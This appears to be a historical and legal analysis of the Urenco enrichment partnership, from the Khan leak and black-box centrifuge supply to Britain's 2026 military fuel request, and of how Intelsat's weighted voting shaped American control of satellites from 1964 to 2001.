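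| Mid-1977 | Showed a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph state secrets | FDO's management |

The early warnings were weak. The ministry could not establish whether Veerman named Khan on the telephone, and in the car with his supervisor he spoke only in general terms. By the time Veerman gave a full account, Khan had been gone for about nine months, but the security service could still have warned the other two governments and watched what Pakistan was buying.

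FDO had reasons to keep quiet. Veerman told the BVD in 1979 that someone at the firm had said Khan's letter would be dangerous for FDO if it reached the police, and had thought it better to burn it. A lawyer who represented FDO later recalled that prosecutors had investigated the firm for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request. A few months after Veerman showed the letter, FDO applied to dismiss him, saying it had too little work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The national ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected to what he had told the security service. In 2020, however, the Dutch authority for whistleblowers concluded that the dismissal probably was connected to his warnings.

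### What the partners were not told

In the 1979 debate Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, explained how the Netherlands had broken the partnership's rules. From the beginning, citizens of any fourth country could see confidential information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed. Nobody asked the committee about Khan, told it that he had gone to Pakistan, or reported the breach until long afterwards, although the treaty required this. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after the press had begun publishing allegations. Lamont said the Dutch had given no satisfactory explanation for their silence.

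The Dutch delay in warning London may have helped Pakistan. Centrifuge motors need a special electricity supply from devices called high-frequency inverters. Britain did not restrict exports of these until November 1978, and Dalyell alleged that a dummy company in Swansea had already bought some in England and sent them to Pakistan. If the warning had come in September 1976, Britain could have acted about two years earlier. Dutch firms were also selling to Pakistan. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, notes the export of 6,500 specially hard tubes from the Netherlands.

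A Dutch interdepartmental working group investigated the affair in 1979. The British government received the group's report in confidence that October, but the Dutch parliament got only a heavily edited version in February 1980, which left out the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a Dutch history of the company. The ministries published the full report, with the names removed, in December 2005.

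The prosecution failed too. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but he won his appeal because of a procedural error. An MP told the Dutch lower house in 2006 that the authorities had sent the summons to the wrong address. Nobody tried him again, and his criminal file has since disappeared, probably destroyed under the ordinary rules for old files.

Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, later suggested that the CIA had been involved and had wanted to keep track of Khan. The justice minister said he knew of no source for this. If Lubbers was right, at least part of the failure was deliberate, but the missing file makes this hard to check.

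Pakistan used the technology to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. In February 2004 Khan admitted selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. The journalist Mark Hibbs, cited by VPRO, concluded from IAEA and American intelligence findings that Iran and Libya had received know-how for the 4M through Pakistan.

### Did joint ownership make the leak likelier?

There is some reason to think the partnership made Khan's theft easier. People working in three languages had to exchange technical reports, which is probably why FDO wanted English versions. Translating them gave Khan the opportunity to take papers home. Because the three countries pooled their work, one badly guarded laboratory could expose all of it. Each government could also assume that the others were vetting their own people properly, so it had less reason to check.

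However, the Netherlands already had a centrifuge programme before the treaty, and a purely Dutch project might well have hired the same subcontractor, which might have hired the same metallurgist. National projects have also leaked, as the Rosenberg case in the United States showed. The treaty's secrecy rules were probably stricter than a national programme's would have been, because two foreign governments had to approve any outsider's access. If the Dutch had asked for that approval, a British or German official would at least have had to consider why a Pakistani citizen needed to see centrifuge reports.

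The leak could have happened without the partnership, though the partnership probably increased the amount there was to steal. Its main fault was failing to prevent the leak, because its vetoes applied only to decisions brought to the Joint Committee. A government that wants to export uranium has to ask the others, and they can refuse. Khan did not ask permission. Only the Dutch could have told the committee, and they would have been reporting their own mistake. Dalyell guessed that officials in The Hague had kept quiet out of embarrassment, in a country where nuclear policy could bring down a government.

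Hibbs and Rengifo report that Iraqi agents, like Khan, stole Urenco's technology, so the problem was probably wider than one careless laboratory.

In 1979 the Joint Committee concluded that its security rules were adequate in principle but that the partners needed to apply them properly. It agreed to monitor compliance more closely and to receive regular reports from the three countries' security authorities. Each government remained responsible for security on its own territory, so the committee still depended on national authorities to report their own failures.

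## How Urenco's technology was supplied without the know-how

Khan could copy centrifuge designs because a subcontractor's staff handled them every day. Urenco's plants now depend on black-box supply, in which a supplier delivers and maintains equipment so that the plant's operator can use it but cannot, in principle, learn how to build it.

### Who makes the centrifuges and who sees inside them

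The centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), headquartered at Capenhurst in England with a branch at Jülich in Germany. Urenco and the French nuclear company Orano, formerly Areva, each own half of it. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, ETC owns and controls all the classified know-how for designing and making them. Urenco had spent more than thirty years developing the technology before it handed the know-how to ETC in 2006 and became a licensed user, like its French competitor.

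Running an enrichment plant takes different knowledge from making a centrifuge. The operator has to feed uranium gas through the cascades, draw off the enriched part and notice when something goes wrong, but does not need to know how to make a cylinder that can spin at such speeds for years without breaking. Making the cylinder is the hard part, and the manufacturing reports Khan took home for translation covered how to do it.

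In practice, Hibbs and Rengifo write, ETC has shared limited amounts of classified information in some "gray" areas. Nuclear regulators needed some of it to judge whether a plant was safe, and the people who built centrifuges for the plants needed some too. In the United States, a few people have received design information at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, and at Urenco's American subsidiary.

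An operator that cannot make centrifuges has to get every replacement from ETC, much as the RAF depended on California for Thor's spare parts. The governments limited this dependence through the treaty that governs ETC, which entitles Urenco and Areva to as many centrifuges as they certify they need.

This secrecy makes the machines hard to copy but does not control what the operator does with them. An operator could enrich uranium far enough for a bomb by sending the gas through more machines, without knowing how any of them was built. The governments therefore also needed promises about how the machines would be used, and inspections to check that those promises were kept.

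### The American plant

Urenco planned a plant in the United States with American partners. The British, Dutch and German governments agreed to let the technology go there and signed the Treaty of Washington with the American government on 24 July 1992. The text is in Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1992). Urenco's plant in New Mexico did not start operating until 2010.

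Under Article III, the Americans may use the technology, the plant and its uranium only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". This restriction still applies after the uranium leaves the plant, and it also covers the plutonium that forms when a reactor burns the fuel. The United States may pass the centrifuge technology only to the other parties to the treaty. It must protect classified documents at least as strictly as the Europeans do, and cannot lower a document's classification without their consent. The American government needs written permission from the three European governments to use information it obtains under the treaty for any other purpose. The treaty lasts 30 years and renews for 15 more unless one side gives notice, but the main restrictions continue for as long as usable technology or material remains under American control.

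The inspection rules were less strict. The United States, which as a nuclear-weapon state does not have to open its plants to the IAEA, agreed to put this plant on the list of sites the agency could inspect. All four governments promised to use their "best endeavors" to see that inspections matched those at Urenco's European plants.

The United States gained a modern enrichment plant on its own soil and could still regulate it as the host state. In return, it gave up any right to use the plant for weapons, to learn from the designs for its own programmes or to pass them to another ally.

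The treaty also had to keep some American secrets from Urenco. Data from the plant could count as restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act, which could have prevented Urenco from seeing how its own machines were performing. The governments got round this in an annex, under which Urenco would receive only data that contained nothing new to it:

1. Urenco writes a guide to the data it expects the plant to produce, based on its European plants and including their rarest failures.
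2. A classification expert approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the data with the guide before Urenco receives them.
3. If some data fall outside the guide, the expert withholds them and the American government considers whether they might be new. It then consults Urenco and the three governments without disclosing the data, so that Urenco can try to show that it already knew.
4. Every year, or at some other regular interval, the Commission checks a random sample of what Urenco has received.

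If a group of centrifuges in New Mexico failed in a way that no European plant had recorded, Urenco would have to persuade the Americans that the failure was familiar without knowing what it was. The governments also admitted that Urenco's own staff, who would be in the plant giving technical support, might already have seen whatever the expert was supposed to withhold.

### France joins

Areva wanted to replace its ageing gaseous diffusion plant as soon as possible, and Urenco had better technology. The two companies agreed to share ETC, but France first had to accept the principles of the Treaty of Almelo. It did so in the Treaty of Cardiff, which the four governments signed on 12 July 2005 and came into force on 1 July 2006. The full text is in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007).

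The treaty set up a Quadripartite Committee to supervise ETC, in which each government has one vote and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides on the sites of ETC's factories, any change in the control of ETC, and any transfer of the technology outside the four countries. France therefore gained a veto over exports of a technology it had not developed. It also gained a secure supply of centrifuges for its own plant.

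In return, France promised that no plant on its territory using ETC's technology would make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Any such plant must also stay under IAEA safeguards, which is a firmer commitment than the American one. If France wants to develop centrifuges commercially outside ETC, it must offer the project to ETC first. Under Article VII, the governments must make sure that owning shares does not give access to classified information. Areva therefore had no right to see ETC's designs, although it owned half of the company.

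The European Commission, which had to clear the deal under competition law, also barred Urenco and Areva from learning each other's commercial secrets through ETC, because the two companies still compete to sell enrichment.

Several of the treaty's security rules deal with failures in the Khan affair. A citizen of any other country can see confidential information only if the committee agrees. A national security agency must promptly tell its counterparts and the committee about any known or reasonably suspected leak, then investigate and report what it has done to prevent another.

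These rules depend on governments to apply them. The Treaty of Almelo had a similar rule about foreign citizens, but the Dutch never asked their partners about Khan. The Quadripartite Committee can call for a report from any national agency, but because it decides unanimously, a government with something to hide could apparently block the request. Prosecution is still left entirely to the country where the leak occurred.

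### Why a sale of Urenco looked safe in 2013

By 2013 the designs belonged to ETC, and four governments were responsible for protecting them. This is partly why Hibbs and Rengifo, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought the proposed sale of Urenco's shares posed little danger.

Britain wanted to sell its third of Urenco to reduce the national debt. The German utilities had even less use for theirs after Germany decided in 2011 to give up nuclear power. The company had nearly 30 percent of the world market for enrichment, and some estimates valued it at about $15 billion. Press reports named possible buyers from Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

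A foreign buyer would have gained influence over Urenco's board, but the board did not control the designs. Shareholders have no seat on the Quadripartite Committee. All three founding governments would have to agree before the buyer could have an enrichment plant in its own country, and weakening the rules would require changing treaties that no government could change alone. Hibbs and Rengifo pointed out that the private German utilities had never challenged the governments' authority over secrecy. One European enrichment expert told them that if a shareholder tried to influence a committee on a matter of proliferation, "the Netherlands would say no".

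They did see some risk that new owners would press governments to relax their oversight of particular operations, and suggested that the three governments sign a new agreement setting out their duties in more detail. The sale never went ahead, so it is not known whether a foreign owner would have applied such pressure.

The argument is convincing on the secrecy of the designs. However, Hibbs and Rengifo were considering the danger from a new owner, which they relied on the governments to contain. They did not consider what would happen if a founding government wanted to use the technology for something else.

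### Britain's request

In November 2024 the British government told Parliament that it was exploring how "to re-establish a nuclear fuel cycle for reactor fuel for defence purposes" (UK Parliament, *Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2024). On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the government had formally asked for its support, and stressed that this was a British government requirement, not its own initiative.

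The fuel is for British submarines, whose reactors use weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making this uranium in 1962 and has since obtained it from the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent arms control experts, thinks doubts about future American supplies prompted the request. The United States has not made highly enriched uranium since 1992 and no longer has a plant that can make it. The panel's *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (July 2026) examines whether the treaties allow Britain to make its own.

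Britain could use Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst to enrich uranium for submarine fuel. The Treaty of Almelo bars the joint company from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but submarine fuel is not a weapon. The treaty also requires safeguards, but Britain's voluntary agreement with the IAEA would let Britain withdraw military material from inspection. The Panel thinks the partners would probably refuse anyway, because they set up Urenco for commercial enrichment.

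The Panel considers a plant outside Urenco more practical. The Treaty of Almelo leaves Britain free to run one, because making fuel for the Royal Navy is not commercial and the treaty's commitments on nuclear weapons do not cover a British state plant. The plant would also be exempt from the safeguards that the treaty requires for Urenco's plants. The Treaty of Cardiff adds no restriction on Britain.

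The three nuclear-weapon states that use the technology therefore have quite different rights:

| | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade uranium for weapons | Forbidden in Urenco's plants but not in a separate state plant | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fuel for naval reactors | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if "peaceful" has its ordinary meaning |

France already uses this freedom. Its only enrichment plant, Georges Besse II, runs on ETC centrifuges and supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors. The United States has hired an American company, BWXT, to build a pilot plant for military enrichment, although Urenco operates an enrichment plant in New Mexico. The Treaty of Washington is probably one of the reasons, though the Panel does not make this connection.

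The Panel goes further and says that the Treaty of Almelo alone would not stop Britain from using the partnership's information or equipment for military purposes, including weapons. This seems too strong for information, because the treaty limits the use of what the partners share. Article IX of the Treaty of Cardiff also bars the four governments from using information they receive under that treaty for anything but the collaboration, unless they agree otherwise.

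Black-box supply may make this restriction easy to avoid. If ETC delivered sealed centrifuges to a British military plant, the government could run them without receiving any drawings. A partner could still object, because the Treaty of Cardiff's definition of classified information includes information built into a machine. No court or arbitrator has considered the point, and a government can block arbitration under the treaty by objecting on security grounds.

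### Who could refuse

Neither the Joint Committee nor the Quadripartite Committee has an explicit power to deny centrifuges to one of the partners, although both can stop exports to outsiders. But Britain has no guaranteed supply, because the entitlement in the Treaty of Cardiff belongs to Urenco and Areva. ETC would have to agree to sell centrifuges to a separate military plant, and the Panel argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could block the sale by telling its representatives in the company to vote against it.

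This is clearest for France, since Orano owns half of ETC. Urenco owns the other half and has three groups of shareholders, so each group's indirect stake in ETC is only a sixth. Whether one group could block a sale depends on the shareholder agreements, whose rules the Panel does not set out. Germany's position was weaker still, because RWE and E.ON owned the German shares and the government would have had to persuade both private companies to vote as it wished.

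The Panel also points out that a refusal would formally be an internal company matter, which the public might never learn about. Under the Treaty of Almelo, a government could at least object to an export as a government, and the Dutch parliament could debate it, as it did over Brazil.

### The Dutch and German answers

The Dutch government replied at once, in a letter to parliament on 29 June. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, wrote that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, so the company was "obliged to cooperate". He added that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. In an accompanying memo, the government said that the request was compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo, and that it could not publish further details. It did not indicate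 that it would ask parliament for approval.

The letter gives two reasons that are hard to reconcile. If Urenco had to cooperate, the Dutch view of the plan made no difference, but if the Dutch could have refused, they chose to agree, and parliament might have expected a debate. The Panel could not tell whether anyone recorded the British reservation in 1970, though it thinks the treaty's drafting allows for one.

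The Dutch government gave assurances that the work would take place only at Capenhurst, not at Almelo or Gronau, according to *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, a report in the left-wing German daily junge Welt. The Laka Foundation accused Berendsen of giving up the strict separation of civil and military nuclear work. It fears that Capenhurst could enrich uranium to any level the British defence ministry wanted, without outside control. Britain says the new fuel cycle will respect its 1995 moratorium on making material for weapons. But the submarines need weapons-grade uranium, so the Panel argues that Britain would have to show that none of it was going into warheads.

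Germany had made no public statement when the Panel wrote, and it answered in July only because the Left party asked in parliament. The environment ministry's state secretary, Rita Schwarzelühr-Sutter, replied that the British plans complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo, and that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, an article in the Berlin newspaper taz, reports that she did not answer whether Urenco's research arm in Gronau would supply services or knowledge to the British programme. The role of ETC's branch at Jülich was also unclear. The Left party's Mareike Hermeier planned to ask what position Berlin had taken with London, given that decisions under the Treaty of Almelo must be unanimous.

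The German assurance keeps German-made uranium out of British submarines but does not cover German work on the centrifuges. That work matters more, because a British plant could use machines partly designed in Germany without importing any uranium.

### Germany's plan to buy in

On 12 November 2026 an unexplained €4 billion item for buying and holding shares in energy companies appeared in Germany's 2027 budget. The next day several newspapers reported that the money was for the third of Urenco that RWE and E.ON own. Sources in the Bundestag confirmed the plan to the German news agency dpa, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026), but the government and the companies would not comment. The price would value all of Urenco at about €12 billion.

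The utilities reportedly want to leave Urenco because it has no strategic value to them now that Germany has closed its reactors, and because the company is doing more military work at Britain's request. RWE has said several times that it would like to sell. E.ON's chief executive, Leonhard Birnbaum, has insisted that E.ON could consider a sale only with the German government's consent, according to taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg*.

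Handelsblatt reported, citing government sources, that Britain had asked Berlin to buy the shares to keep Urenco under European control. American interest in buying into the company had apparently hurried the decision (Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, a Swedish report, relays the story). Bauchmüller, Höhne and colleagues write in the Süddeutsche Zeitung (*Was auf die Bürger mit dem 560-Milliarden-Haushalt zukommt*) that Urenco itself is to produce highly enriched uranium for the submarines. No government has confirmed this, but if it is true, the partners have accepted the arrangement that the Panel thought they would probably refuse.

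The Bundestag was due to take its final vote on the budget in the week of 23 to 27 November, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*. Buying the shares would leave Germany's vote in the Joint Committee unchanged but give it a direct vote inside Urenco, and so some say over ETC, where the partners would have to act to refuse Britain centrifuges. But a government that bought the shares at Britain's request would be unlikely to use them against the British plan. Germany, which has promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, would also become part-owner of a company helping to fuel nuclear-armed submarines.

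In 2013 governments were ready to sell the shares, and Carnegie's analysts thought the treaties mattered far more than ownership. If the reports are right, the German government is now willing to pay €4 billion for ownership, partly to keep the Americans out.

### The limits of secrecy

The restrictions on access seem to have protected the know-how, since the thefts that Hibbs and Rengifo mention, by Pakistani and Iraqi agents, happened in the 1970s and 1980s, before ETC took over the designs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because later thefts may not have been discovered yet. Khan had been gone for years before Dutch officials worked out how much he could have taken.

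They gave the partners no protection against Britain changing its purpose. Britain can use ETC's centrifuges to fuel its submarines without stealing anything or breaking into a sealed machine. Only a promise about use, such as the one the Americans made in 1992, could have ruled this out. The difference probably reflects what each country could offer at the time. The United States wanted a technology that belonged to others and had to accept their terms. Britain was a founder with its own centrifuges and, if the Dutch account is right, made sure in 1970 to keep the military option.

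The partners could still withhold the machines. But Britain had developed centrifuges before the partnership, and ETC has its headquarters there, so a refusal might only delay a British plant. It would also mean a quarrel with an ally over submarines that the Dutch government regards as part of its own defence.

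## Intelsat and weighted voting, 1964–2001

Intelsat owned the first global network of communications satellites. Its members' votes depended on how much they had invested, and the United States started with 61 percent of the votes. In Urenco, each of the three founding governments had one vote, however much of the company its country owned. Because Intelsat controlled no weapons, its members argued mostly about money, contracts and who would run the network.

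### Why the United States shared

The United States could have built the satellites alone. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written for a meeting with European governments that February, estimated that no European country could launch a communications satellite with its own rockets for several years. A competing European system was many years away. The United States also had the money. In June 1964 the company in charge of the American effort raised $200 million by selling shares, and it had ordered its first satellite before any other country joined.

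Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a research report that recommends Intelsat as a model for AI projects, traces the decision to share the satellite system mainly to the Cold War. After launching Sputnik, the Soviet Union put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Through Vice President Johnson, they recommended landing on the moon and building a global satellite system, and Kennedy announced both plans to Congress in May. The Americans already led in communications satellites, so the second plan promised a quick success, as well as influence over the television and telephone links of newly independent countries. Imposing the system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, which gave Washington a reason to share it.

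The government also feared a monopoly by AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States. AT&T told regulators in the summer of 1960 that it wanted to build its own satellite system, and it was working on satellites in medium-altitude orbits. Satellites at that height move across the sky, so a network needs many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. A satellite about 22,300 miles up circles the Earth once a day and stays above the same spot. Three such satellites can cover almost everything except the polar regions, according to *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal. The medium-altitude technology was further developed, but officials expected AT&T to serve only the rich countries that had most of the call traffic. The American military also preferred the high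 orbit because its ground stations could be simple and perhaps portable.

The third reason was practical. A telephone call to France had to come down at a ground station in France, which the French government would have to build or let Americans build. The United States also needed other countries to agree to reserve radio frequencies for satellites, and each country had one vote in the international body that decided this.

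Forethought emphasises that Washington committed itself to a shared system without consulting its allies and without much pressure from them. This is fair as an account of 1962, but it makes the choice look freer than it was, because the State Department accepted that the system needed some European participation to be commercially viable. Washington could still choose how much to share. It could have leased channels to foreign telephone services, which, according to the position paper, would be simpler and would retain "maximum managerial control in the United States". Joint ownership was the more generous option, and the Americans took it up again in early 1964, when Britain seemed ready to invest.

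Congress had created the American partner through the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The Defense Department had wanted private ownership because it expected this to be faster, while the State and Justice Departments preferred public ownership. The compromise was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with a legal duty to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies got half the shares and the public got the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the President appointed three more directors. Comsat formally came into being on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978), the company's own short history.

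### The negotiations of 1964

Comsat wanted to negotiate with one country at a time, but the Europeans refused. In March 1964, Abram Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* that they were irritated with the company and had shown a high degree of unity. Their spokesman had written that they were "determined to negotiate in common". British and French officials attached great political importance to negotiating jointly, since together they were leading the rest of Western Europe.

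According to Forethought, the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. Their best remaining option was to bargain as a bloc. The Americans responded by insisting that Canada, Japan and Australia join the talks as a counterweight.

They kept the United Nations out, partly because they wanted weighted voting and expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. Western Europeans had reason to agree, because weighted voting also gave them more influence than most other countries; Britain explicitly looked to the International Monetary Fund as a model (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*).

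The Soviet Union accepted an American offer of talks in February 1964 but did not join Intelsat. According to the State Department's document collection *Communication Satellites*, Chayes advised waiting until June to hold the talks, when negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along that the "risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". The United States officially wanted a single system for the whole world, but it preferred that the Soviet Union join after the terms were settled. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State* records that when the two sides met, American officials said that their country had pioneered the technology and would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

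The Defense Department and Comsat wanted the civilian satellites to carry US military traffic too, and one version of the plan would have reserved half of a 24-satellite system for it. The European governments called the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part. Chet Holifield, who had earlier inspected NATO's nuclear bases, complained to President Johnson in May that the talks with Comsat were delaying the military's own satellites. The armed forces ended up with a separate system, probably in part because of the European objections. Holifield also cited the extra weight and complexity of a military satellite and the possibility that Comsat would choose the wrong orbit for it.

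### What the interim agreements provided

The final conference met in Washington from 21 to 24 July 1964, and governments began signing on 20 August. Governments signed a treaty, and either governments or telecommunications bodies they chose, such as Canada's overseas telecommunications corporation, signed a second, more commercial agreement. Comsat signed the second agreement for the United States. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces both texts.

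The members jointly owned the satellites and the equipment for controlling them, in proportion to what each paid. The expected cost was $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million, Britain's to $16.8 million and the Vatican's to $100,000. Users paid a charge that covered running costs and gave the investors a return. The ground stations that handled the calls were not jointly owned, so each country could have its own. A country that shut its station could cut off only its own traffic.

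The Interim Communications Satellite Committee made the decisions, and Comsat managed the system for it. Comsat prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose contractors and operated the satellites. It was also the largest investor and held the American votes. The committee had to approve any equipment contract worth more than $500,000, but Comsat evaluated the bids and made the recommendation.

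The rules on contracts and inventions gave the partners less than short descriptions suggest. Contracts were to go to the bidder with the best equipment at the best price. Comsat would try to spread the work among members according to their investment only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American firms had a long lead, so this tie-break probably helped other members little at first.

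Forethought lists "free access to all inventions" among the benefits of membership. Members and their companies could use the inventions and technical data from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites, and anything about rockets was excluded. A British company could use the information to compete for an Intelsat contract but not to build a British satellite network, and launching one would still have required an American rocket. Even so, this arrangement was far more open than the black-box supply of Urenco's centrifuges.

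### Counting the votes

The annex to the second agreement set out the shares of the 19 founding members. Votes were proportional to these shares, which the negotiators had based on estimates of international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, and calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American figure.

The initial American share was 61.0 percent, according to both the annex and the law journal's 1965 note. The other 18 shares add up to 39.0, which brings the total to 100. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1, probably because somebody swapped two digits.

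The error would be trivial except for the rule on new members. All later members together could receive at most 17 percent, and the shares of the founders would shrink in proportion to make room. The founders would then hold 83 percent of the total, so each would keep 83 percent of its original share:

- 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6
- 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9

Forethought also says that the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent, which is about right but does not follow from a starting share of 60.1 percent. New members could reduce the share to 50.6 percent at worst. It could fall further only if the United States declined to pay its part of some extra cost and others paid instead. If new members joined one after another, each arrival would also shrink the shares of earlier newcomers, so the founders would lose slightly less.

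| | Votes at the start | Votes if new members held the full 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.6 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.3 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| New members | 0 | 17.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with at least 50.6 percent, could always pass or block them alone. These decisions included approving a particular ground station and giving instructions to the manager. Comsat, which was the manager and also cast the American votes, could therefore defeat an instruction to itself unless the matter was on a list of more important decisions.

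Fourteen kinds of decision needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more, which at the start meant 73.5 votes. They included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system and Comsat's fee as manager. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them, so the United States needed some European support to make these decisions.

With those three countries on its side, it was four votes short, and Britain (8.4), France (6.1) or West Germany (6.1) could each have supplied them. No single ally could therefore veto a decision on the 14 matters. Western Europe could do so as a bloc, unless members that together held four or more votes sided with it.

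The Americans had a way round the European bloc for the early satellites. If the committee had not decided certain matters within 60 days, the threshold dropped from 12.5 extra votes to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. Britain, with 8.4, could not have met the threshold alone. A quorum also required members with at least 8.5 votes besides the Americans, so Canada, Australia and Japan could have provided it even if every European member stayed away.

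| Decision, at the start | Votes needed | Could the United States pass it alone? | Could Western Europe block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | Yes, if enough members attended | No |
| The 14 listed matters | 73.5 | No | Yes, if it stayed nearly united |
| Some listed matters after 60 days | 69.5 | No | No, if Canada, Australia and Japan backed the Americans |

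The 60-day rule was narrower than Forethought's description suggests. It covered only the choice of satellite for the basic global network, as well as budgets, contracts and launches for that network and the experimental phase before it. Later expansion always needed the full 12.5.

The Europeans' veto was also weaker than it looked in 1964, because the thresholds stayed fixed while members' shares changed as new countries joined. The votes of Canada, Australia and Japan shrank, but the newcomers had votes of their own. Once the newcomers held about 4.4 percent, the United States could get the 12.5 extra votes it needed from them and those three countries, without a single European vote. Some newcomers would surely have sided with Europe, so the United States could not have counted on this majority. The American veto was much safer, because under the same formula the other members could have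 outvoted the United States on a listed matter only if its share had fallen to 43.75 percent.

### One system, because there was one launcher

The treaty's preamble expressed a wish for "a single global commercial communications satellite system", but none of its articles forbade a member to build a regional one. Forethought, however, writes that the interim agreements disallowed regional systems. In practice, a member such as France or Germany would have had no way to launch its own satellite, because the only rockets available to members were American, and in 1965 a presidential directive barred US launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

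Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, into orbit over the Atlantic in April 1965. The United States got the stationary orbit it wanted, and a third satellite completed global coverage in 1969, about two years later than the treaty had planned. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that 500 million people watched the moon landing that July through the new network. Intersputnik, the Soviet rival to Intelsat, began in 1971 and stayed small.

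### The renegotiation

The Europeans had agreed to American control partly because the treaty described it as temporary. In its position paper, the State Department had predicted that American bargaining power would probably peak in the early years, and that assurances about the later organisation might be the "price" of letting Comsat manage the first one. The American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

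The treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months, with the aim of having new agreements in effect by 1 January 1970. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and give all parties a chance to help set general policy. The treaty did not commit its parties to removing Comsat or reducing the American vote.

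The committee reported in December 1968 and the conference opened in Washington in February 1969. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, recalled in an interview published by COMSAT History that Intelsat had about 69 members by then. Most had played no part in writing the original terms.

The other members disagreed among themselves at that conference about how contracts should be awarded. The treaty's rule favoured countries with advanced industries, and Venezuela and several other delegations wanted a different one. According to INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee IV of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), the British delegate replied that the committee should first settle the right purchasing policy and only then consider whether "compensation" for some countries was necessary.

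A second conference in early 1970 also failed to finish the work, but Japan and Australia offered a compromise there that became the basis for a draft. Both countries helped to negotiate the end of American control, although the Americans had brought them in as a counterweight to Europe. The final conference agreed the text in May 1971, governments began signing in August, and the definitive agreements came into force in February 1973.

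Intelsat's 1971 agreements reduced American influence in three ways. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much of the system the United States used. They required Comsat to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff after a transition that ended in 1979. They also created an Assembly of Parties in which each country had one vote, although a board with seats based on investment supervised daily operations. With 40 percent, the United States could no longer pass anything alone. It could still have blocked anything that needed a two-thirds majority, but it would have lost its veto under the old formula for listed matters.

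The fourth change was a procedure, in Article XIV of the definitive agreements, for members who wanted a satellite system separate from Intelsat's. The agreements kept the language of one global network, but the Assembly would give its finding on proposals for separate ones. The negotiators were unsure how much a negative finding would matter. In a letter written during the talks, the State Department called the wording ambiguous and wanted it clarified, because the United States had already given European ministers assurances about what it would do if the finding was negative. The department wanted a strong Intelsat, but it also wanted European help with the space programme that would follow Apollo.

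### How the single system came apart

Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, before the definitive agreements were in force, and the first American one followed in 1974. France and West Germany also launched Symphonie, a regional satellite, in 1974, on an American rocket. European telephone authorities set up their own organisation, Eutelsat, in 1977, and Europe's first launcher, Ariane, was ready in 1979. The Europeans now had an alternative to Intelsat, which they had lacked in 1964. Arab states and Indonesia also set up satellite systems.

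These systems took traffic within countries and regions and left most of the business between continents to Intelsat. The United States, which had wanted a single system more than any other country and had once used its rockets to protect it, opened that business to competitors. In 1983 American companies applied for permission to run private satellites across the Atlantic. John Roberts, then a young White House lawyer, described one of these applications, by the Orion Satellite Corporation, as the "first breach" in Intelsat's profitable position in a memo (*Letter to Craig Fuller Requesting Meeting to Discuss the Orion North Atlantic*, 1983). President Reagan approved competition in 1984.

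The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Fibre suits busy routes between two fixed points. During the 1990s Intelsat lost its telephone traffic on such routes and turned to other services and to places without cables.

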